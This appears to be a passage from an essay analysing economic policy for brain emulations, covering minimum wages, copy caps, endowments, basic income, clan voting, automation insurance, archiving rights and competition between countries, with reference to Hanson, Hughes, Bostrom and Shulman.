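|---|---|---|---|
| A biological human with few savings | $15,000 | $20,000 | 0.75 |
| One emulated lawyer | $12,000 | $10,000 | 1.2 |
| Her clan of a million | $12 billion | $10 billion | 1.2 |

The lawyer has the lowest income, but only the biological human can't afford to live. If the law treats the clan as a single person, that person is one of the richest in the world.

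Hanson was inclined to treat copies as separate people, because they diverge quickly. He would also give less weight to the higher living costs of biological humans who had refused to become emulations, since emulations cost less to support. Hughes made a similar argument about people who might one day refuse a cure for a disability, but he worried about treating everyone who kept their body as undeserving. Hanson's position seems harsh if becoming an emulation means having one's brain cut into sections, which many philosophers would regard as dying.

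### Minimum wages and limits on copying

Hanson uses a hypothetical emulation, John Smith, to show how employers would evade a minimum wage. Running an emulation costs $1 a year, the legal minimum is $100 a year, and Smith's new business needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies are unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or know how many workers each product requires.

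Because of such evasion, Hanson found it hard to imagine a government holding wages above about ten times their unregulated level, and concluded that they would still be very low by today's standards. But a tenfold increase would be enough to end poverty among emulations. An emulation who earns $10 a year and costs $1 to run could lose 90 per cent of her income and survive. The wage would be too low only for biological humans competing for the same jobs.

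A minimum wage would make clients pay more per worker and hire fewer workers. At $50,000 a year, with an elasticity of demand of 2, there would be work for 4 million lawyers. If 69 million already existed when the law took effect, 65 million would lose their jobs and, without other help, their hardware. A minimum wage introduced after mass copying would therefore cause the evictions it was meant to prevent.

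A cap of 4 million copies would produce the same $50,000 wage without creating unemployed lawyers, if it were in place from the start. But a company that owned the licence to run one of the lawyers could pay her $12,000 and keep the other $38,000. She would benefit from the cap only if she owned the licence herself and could not sell it when she was desperate.

Employers could also get around a cap on the number of copies by running each legal copy faster. One lawyer running at 1,000 times human speed could draft as many contracts as 1,000 lawyers at ordinary speed. Officials would also have to limit total computing time and apply any minimum wage to each hour the worker experienced.

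Hughes's rule on computing time would mostly affect short-lived copies. A permanent lawyer who works 84 hours of a 168-hour week already has half her computing time to herself, if sleep counts. A copy made for one day works almost the whole time she runs. Reserving 30 per cent of her computing time for her own use would raise the hardware cost of each working hour from $1.14 to $1.63, which is still below the permanent worker's $2.28. Employers could evade the rule by counting professional reading as personal time.

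All these rules require someone to know what is happening inside private computers. Hughes hoped that technology would make this affordable. He gave the example of speeding, saying he broke the limit every day on his way to work but had received only two tickets in ten years. If cars reported their own speed, the state could enforce the limit fully, and voters might then decide to raise it. He granted that democracies can spend huge sums on policing and damage their own liberties. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a tentative list of principles, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also conclude that society must be able to monitor privately owned computers, since someone could imprison, copy or murder a mind inside one unnoticed. They suggest using inspectors who forget what they have seen, like Hanson's police copies.

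### An endowment for each copy

Shulman and Bostrom test rules for digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same rules for people in similar circumstances. They imagine that anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. A few irresponsible parents could soon bankrupt any welfare system, so societies would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by issuing permits under a quota or by requiring parents to deposit enough money in advance to meet the child's needs.

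For an emulation with a running cost of $10,000 a year and a return of 5 per cent, the deposit would be

$10,000 ÷ 0.05 = $200,000

Endowing 69 million lawyers would take $13.8 trillion. The creator would pay, or an investor who expected a share of the copy's wages.

This rule might not raise wages at all once investors had enough capital. Suppose an investor provides the $200,000, which pays for the lawyer's hardware. She earns $12,000, keeps $2,000 and gives him $10,000. That is his 5 per cent return, so he can afford to fund new lawyers at the same wage as before. But if clients stop needing her, he loses his income and she keeps running, so the endowment moves the risk of obsolescence from her to him.

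The size of the fund needed to keep an emulation running depends on future returns, which nobody knows. While the economy doubled every month, about $1,200 would provide $10,000 a year for running costs. If the boom then ended and returns fell to 5 per cent a year, $1,200 would keep the emulation running for about six weeks.

Creators might fill the endowment with worthless assets, such as shares in their own failing company. They might also make only copies that end the same day, which cost about $14 each to run. If the law let them deposit just that amount, deletion would become the cheapest way to comply. Enforcement would need independent trustees to hold the money and data centres that refused to start a copy without proof of the deposit.

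### A common income

A basic income leaves the cost with taxpayers, so creators have no reason to hold back. Suppose a common fund starts by paying everyone, emulated or biological, $10,000 a year. The population doubles every month and the fund doubles every two months. After t months,

income per head = $10,000 × 2^(t/2) ÷ 2^t

After a year the fund is 64 times larger and the population is 4,096 times larger, so each person receives about $156 a year. That would run an emulation at human speed for less than six days, and it wouldn't feed a biological human for long either. This would happen even if every claim were honest, and the money would run out sooner if people registered the same emulation twice or claimed for one who was switched off.

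Shulman and Bostrom point out that dividing the money by need wouldn't help biological humans, because most of it would go to digital minds, who are much cheaper to keep alive. A government that wanted to keep its biological citizens alive would have to favour them openly or restrict copying. In this example, it could keep paying $10,000 if the population grew no faster than the fund, which grows by about 41 per cent a month.

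Openly favouring humans over emulations is hard to defend. Some digital minds may be so unlike us that we owe them different things, but Shulman and Bostrom say this doesn't apply to emulations. They mention that states already give more to their own citizens than to needier foreigners, and that people once used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other groups.

*Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse the claims of one exceptional mind with the combined claims of many. A quota would limit only the combined claims. Each emulation would still be cheaper to help than a biological human, so it would come first if aid went wherever it did the most good.

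### Income and votes for clans

A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18* proposed that the common fund pay each clan instead. A clan receiving $10 million a year could support 1,000 members on $10,000 each or 10,000 members on $1,000 each. The participant also suggested that copies who grow apart from their clan could apply for independence, under a yearly quota tied to economic growth. While waiting for a place, they could stay in the clan, run very slowly or be switched off.

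Another participant asked what would protect members from their own clan. A clan that is allowed to delete copies it can't afford can also threaten them with deletion. The proposer suggested something like child protection services, which would place abused copies with other clans. A third objection was that most people would belong to the clans that copied most. If 999 clans have one member each and another has a million, the average clan could be comfortable while almost everybody was poor.

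Votes raise a similar problem, because if each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies could win an election. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share her vote with her copies. A lawyer and her 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote each, even copies whose opinions had completely changed. Hughes raised the possibility of a parliament with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. A million copies of Alice could dominate the chamber for bodies but would count only once in the chamber for personalities. Hughes said he found the question troubling and didn't know the answer.

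A clan could evade these rules by altering a copy just enough for her to count as a new person. Officials would need a register of minds and an agreed test of when a copy had become someone else, and that test would be partly arbitrary. Bostrom and Shulman add that a government might limit the political power of copies mass-produced illegally. This would avoid rewarding the crime with extra votes, but it would also punish the copies for what their creator did.

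In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson suggests holding all copies responsible for a crime committed by any one of them. If courts punished crimes with fines where possible, clans could buy insurance against their members' behaviour.

### Insurance against lost earnings

Hanson considers insurance the most obviously helpful policy against sudden automation, and describes it in his blog post *Robots took most jobs insurance*. The insurance would have to be in place before the jobs disappeared.

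The scheme starts by defining a precise event, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in under ten years, before a set date. A bank buys a broad mix of shares, bonds and property from around the world, and splits each unit into two claims. Workers buy the claim that becomes the whole unit if the event happens, and investors buy the one that becomes the whole unit if it doesn't. If a unit costs $100 and the market price of the workers' claim is $5, investors pay $95 for theirs and make a profit if the event doesn't happen. The bank takes no risk, because it already holds the assets for either outcome.

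Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 per cent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. At a fair price, though, $300 buys a payout of only about $30,000, or one year's wages. That would be plenty if the money then doubled every month, but at a 5 per cent return it would provide $1,500 a year. Replacing the whole wage at that return would take a payout of $600,000 and a premium of $6,000 a year.

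The insurance would also need a careful definition of the event that triggers payment. If official statistics counted emulations as workers, the labour force would grow even as biological humans lost their jobs, and the insurance would never pay out. People would have strong reasons to dispute the figures, so the scheme would depend on honest statisticians and on courts that still worked after the upheaval. Hanson says that current regulations may prevent firms from selling such insurance to workers.

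The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged the rest of society. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. He prefers to fund support from global assets rather than local taxes, because a whole region can become poor at once.

Insurance would help emulations less, because so many of them could go out of date so often. Suppose the lawyer spends her spare $2,000 a year on insurance against losing her trade. If the risk is 1 per cent a year and the premium is fair, this covers her for the full $200,000 endowment. If the risk is 20 per cent a year, it covers her for $10,000, enough to keep her running for one more year.

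### A right to be archived or retired

A government could forbid anyone to delete emulations instead of guaranteeing them an income. A right to be archived would be very cheap. Filling one position with a new copy each day produces 365 files a year. Saving them at about 10 cents each costs $37 plus long-term storage, compared with about $5,000 for the hardware the copies use. Employers could pay for archiving through a small charge on each new copy.

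Employers could also cheat easily, because an emulation who isn't running can't complain that someone has erased her. Inspectors would have to check a random sample of files against a public register, and the archive would need protection from thieves. Somebody would need a duty to restart the copies eventually. Bostrom and Shulman propose something similar for early AIs that developers restrict for safety. Developers would save these AIs' states so that society could compensate the AIs once it was safe to do so.

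A right to slow retirement would give an emulation some life immediately, at 1/200 of human speed, for an endowment of only $1,000. Retiring all 69 million permanent lawyers would cost $69 billion. If the right also covered day copies, one position would produce 365 new retirees a year, at a cost of $365,000. Employers would stop using day copies, or try to persuade officials that a day-old copy was still the same person as the original. A law could set a minimum age for the right, but employers might then delete copies just before they reached it.

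### Dividing resources with biological humans

Shulman and Bostrom also compare three ways to divide everything society owns: giving it all to humans, giving it all to minds that are exceptionally efficient at turning resources into well-being, or giving those minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would find the third option almost as good as giving the efficient minds everything. Humans might also find it at least 90 per cent as good as owning everything, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger.

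The bargain would be bad for humans at first. If the economy doubled every month, 0.01 per cent of output would equal only about 41 per cent of the original economy after a year, and it would take 14 months to exceed the original economy. Any such agreement would therefore have to let humans keep a much larger share early on.

*Propositions* offers several minimum shares for humanity, beginning with the easiest to justify. The first is that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. Each person might also receive a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which for 8 billion people adds up to less than a thousandth of 1 per cent. More ambitiously, existing humanity might control about 10 per cent of these resources.

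It would be harder to make the agreement last once humans were a tiny minority. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars and revolutions might come as often in digital time as they have in human history. If emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed and had a revolution every 200 subjective years, a biological human would live through five a year. In the earlier paper they suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. Nobody could design an emulation's values from scratch, but governments could choose to scan people who supported the arrangement. Competition for cheap workers might then replace those people's emulations with others that didn't support it.

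The LessWrong post *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises parts of the 2023 list as too conservative and too closely modelled on human rights. In the comments, one of the list's authors described it as "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". The criticism is weaker for emulations, which would be like humans apart from being so easy to copy.

### Competition between jurisdictions

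Competition between countries, which made Shulman doubt a ban on superorganisms, would threaten these rules too. Suppose two economies start at the same size. One doubles every month, and the other restricts copying and doubles every two months. After a year the first has grown by a factor of 2¹² = 4,096 and the second by 2⁶ = 64, so the first is 64 times as large. Its typical resident might be poorer, but its government could tax a far larger economy to pay for weapons, and its firms could outbid foreign rivals for chips and metals.

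In the io9 interview, Hanson predicts that if most human-dominated countries are cautious about the first emulations, the new economy will grow in the few that aren't, and those places "would soon dominate the world". He expects the rules that last to be those that make a place more competitive, such as better auctions for city land and intellectual property laws that encourage innovation.

In the debate with Hughes, Hanson said that enforcing a high minimum wage would require global governance, because it would mean preventing "free wage zones" anywhere. "Here we agree," Hughes replied. Hanson took this as a reason to expect low wages, while Hughes, who had long supported stronger democratic institutions, took it as a reason to build them at a global level. Even a large country acting alone might fail, because a clan could run its copies wherever the rules were weakest. Bostrom and Shulman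 observe that groups of selfless copies spread over several countries could survive whatever one government did to them.

The countries with strict rules might still have some leverage if they made most of the world's chips. They could refuse to sell hardware to anyone who allowed unlimited copying, and a permissive economy can't double every month without new computers. The embargo would work only until that economy built its own factories, which might not take long with emulated engineers running at high speed.

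How long a country could keep a rule by itself depends on how much the rule slows its growth. The 64-fold gap assumes that restricting copying halves the rate of growth. If a rule reduced the number of doublings in a year by 5 per cent, from 12 to 11.4, the country's rival would be only about one and a half times its size after a year. Compulsory archiving would probably slow growth much less than that. A strict cap on copies would slow it far more, and without a worldwide agreement it would be one of the first rules countries abandoned.
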